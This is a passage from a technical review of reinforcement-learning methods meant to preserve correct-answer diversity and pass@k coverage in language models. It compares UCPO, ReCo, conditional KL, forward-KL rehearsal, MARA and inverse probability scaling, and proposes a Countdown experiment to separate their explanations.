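These tasks suit the method unusually well. The method estimates answer frequencies from repeats within a group, and the answers here are short enough to repeat. The recovery rate also rewards giving all valid answers equal probability, as the method does. The paper doesn't report the starting model's recovery rate, so the gains could include answers that the model never produced before training.

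The result is also sensitive to settings. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and minimum estimated frequency. The main table reports the best combination's result. With groups of eight, raising the minimum from 0.1 to 0.2 increased recovery from 27.5% to 42.0%, although it cut the multiplier for an answer seen once from 8 to 5. The weaker correction did better, which suggests that undoing the bias towards common answers is not all that matters.

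*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO) tests its remedy on ordinary mathematics, where two sampled answers are almost never identical. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, and no run used a KL penalty.

| Model | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: UCPO | Pass@64: GRPO | Pass@64: UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
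| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

The gains are consistent but modest. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 13 points, or 4 of 30 problems, for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. UCPO also raised the share of unique equations from 0.182 to 0.215.

Other methods came close to UCPO on some models. Adding entropy to each answer's advantage gave a pass@64 of 83.1% on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Rewarding success within a group of attempts gave 77.9% on the smaller one, but its pass@1 was almost 5 points below UCPO's. The results table shows that UCPO beats GRPO, but it has no scores for the starting models, so it can't show how much lost coverage UCPO restores.

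ReCo modifies GRPO by giving less weight to answers with a high average token probability and making larger updates at tokens where the model still has plausible alternatives. Average pass@64 rose by 3.1 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 3.6 on the 7-billion-parameter version and 11.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

The weight on whole answers probably contributes little to this. It is 1/(G·p̄), where G is the group size and p̄ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Two answers with average log-probabilities of −0.20 and −0.25 per token get weights that differ by only 5%, even if one answer is millions of times as probable as the other.

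The formula can also strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward, an effect Park and colleagues do not discuss. With groups of eight and a p̄ of 0.82, every answer gets a weight of about 0.15. This weight doesn't apply to the KL penalty, which the researchers kept the same as in GRPO. If the runs used a penalty and the code follows the formula, the penalty was more than six times as strong relative to the reward as in the GRPO runs. This could partly explain why ReCo's answers stayed more varied while its reward rose more slowly.

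*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* proposes conditional KL as a remedy, which penalises changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers but does not constrain the wrong ones. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on MATH with GRPO, a strong ordinary KL penalty kept the correct answers varied but limited accuracy. Conditional KL with a weight of 1 preserved about as much entropy among correct answers as ordinary KL with a weight of 0.3, and its accuracy was consistently higher.

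After 20 passes through the training data, the model trained without a penalty was the most accurate on tests similar to the training set, but its pass@k collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder test. Conditional KL did better than ordinary KL on the tests overall. It penalises the reverse KL from the policy's correct answers to the reference's, so preserving variety does not require forward KL.

### Comparing gains on matching models and tasks

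*The Choice of Divergence* and Park and colleagues both trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, and both report pass@64 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Averaging the three benchmarks gives the closest available comparison between a change to the divergence and a change to the updates:

| | Llama: forward-KL paper | Llama: ReCo paper | Qwen: forward-KL paper | Qwen: ReCo paper |
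|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.8 | 49.6 | 69.2 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 46.7 | 36.4 | 68.0 | 62.4 |
| Remedy | 51.1 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.6 |

On Llama, ReCo scored almost 12 points higher than GRPO, and forward-KL rehearsal scored between 4 and 5 points higher. Both methods finished less than 2 points below their own starting scores, so ReCo's gain looks larger mainly because its GRPO baseline fell much further. On Qwen, forward-KL rehearsal scored 5.6 points higher than GRPO and ReCo scored 4.2 points higher, and both models ended above their starting scores. The two methods can't be ranked from these figures because the benchmarks are small and the training set-ups differ.

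MARA and inverse probability scaling were evaluated on the same drug discovery test, in which a language model writes molecules as text. The reward combines predicted binding to a protein with ease of synthesis, and the ALL-AMIDE task also restricts which reactions the synthesis may use. The table shows how many unique molecules scored above a threshold. Both papers use REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for molecules, as the baseline.

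| Task and threshold | REINVENT, MARA paper | MARA | REINVENT, IPS paper | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 418 | 1,580 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 1 | 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 0 | 20 |

The REINVENT baseline found one good molecule in the IPS-GRPO paper and 5,433 in the other, so the two papers' gains over it are not comparable. Different evaluation budgets explain some of the gap. The IPS-GRPO paper's runs on ALL-AMIDE could evaluate up to 5,000 molecules, and the other paper's REINVENT runs must have evaluated more than that to find 5,433 good ones.

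MARA found between 4% and 12% more molecules than REINVENT, although the gain at the higher SYNTH threshold was well within the variation between runs. The molecules were no more varied in structure. By one count, the number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59 on SYNTH at the lower threshold and rose from 35 to 36 on ALL-AMIDE. IPS-GRPO's gains are much larger, but it replaced REINVENT's learning algorithm as well as scaling the rewards, and there was no run of plain GRPO to show how much the scaling contributed.

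### Whether a successful remedy identifies the cause

Several of these methods change the score of a rare correct answer in almost the same way, whatever cause they aim to correct. The α-divergence method scores a correct answer as (p/π)^(1−α) − 1, where p is the answer's probability under the filtered reference. When α is close to 1, this is approximately −(1 − α) log(π/p). A wrong answer scores −1, so a correct answer's lead over a wrong one is about

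1 − (1 − α) log(π/p).

Since p is the reference probability divided by a constant, this is the ordinary penalised reward with β = 1 − α, up to a constant that is the same for all correct answers. The only other difference is that, as under Conditional KL, the penalty doesn't apply to wrong answers. MARA also adds a multiple of −log π to the score of each good answer, but it doesn't favour good answers that have a higher reference probability.

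In the earlier example, the reference makes two correct answers equally likely, but the policy gives them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. With α at 0.9, the rare answer scores 0.32 more than the common one. With β at 0.1, it scores 0.29 more under an ordinary KL penalty in the reward, under Conditional KL and under MARA. These methods are supposed to repair different things, namely the divergence, the balance among correct answers and the target, yet they affect this pair almost equally. This similarity may also explain why an ordinary penalty with β = 0.1 prevented most of the losses on Lean.

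UCPO and inverse probability scaling push in the same direction but harder, because they divide by an estimate of the answer's probability instead of taking its logarithm. If any of these methods restores coverage, then something in ordinary training was removing rare correct answers, and counteracting it helps. The cause could still be reverse KL, a slightly uneven reward, or noise and the faster growth of common answers.

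Rehearsal, by contrast, adds answers that the policy might no longer sample. Its success suggests that missing data contribute to the loss but does not explain why the policy stopped sampling those answers.

An experiment to separate the explanations would have to vary the KL direction, the target distribution and the updates independently. Countdown would suit it because researchers can list the solutions and compute the model's probability of each. They could fit the same language model by forward and by reverse KL, with either the filtered reference or a uniform distribution over the correct solutions as the target. For each combination, they would vary the learning rate and the number of samples while keeping the total training time fixed. They would start some runs from the reference and others from a collapsed policy, then compare all the models at equal accuracy.

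The explanations predict different results:

- If the target is the cause, the final odds between solutions should match those calculated from the target, whatever the learning rate or starting point.
- If reverse KL is the cause because the model can't represent the target, the gap between the two directions should survive long training from either start, and should shrink in larger models.
- If the updates are the cause, coverage should change with the learning rate, the number of samples and the starting point, even when the direction and the target stay the same.

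Kruszewski and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the divergence's direction, since it varies the divergence while keeping the target fixed. But changing α also changes the size and noise of the updates, so the experiment does not separate these effects from that of direction. Raising α during training, as they propose, would help to separate the effect of the training path from that of the final optimum. That experiment would still need to control for update size, for example by rescaling the scores so that every value of α moves the policy equally far at each step.
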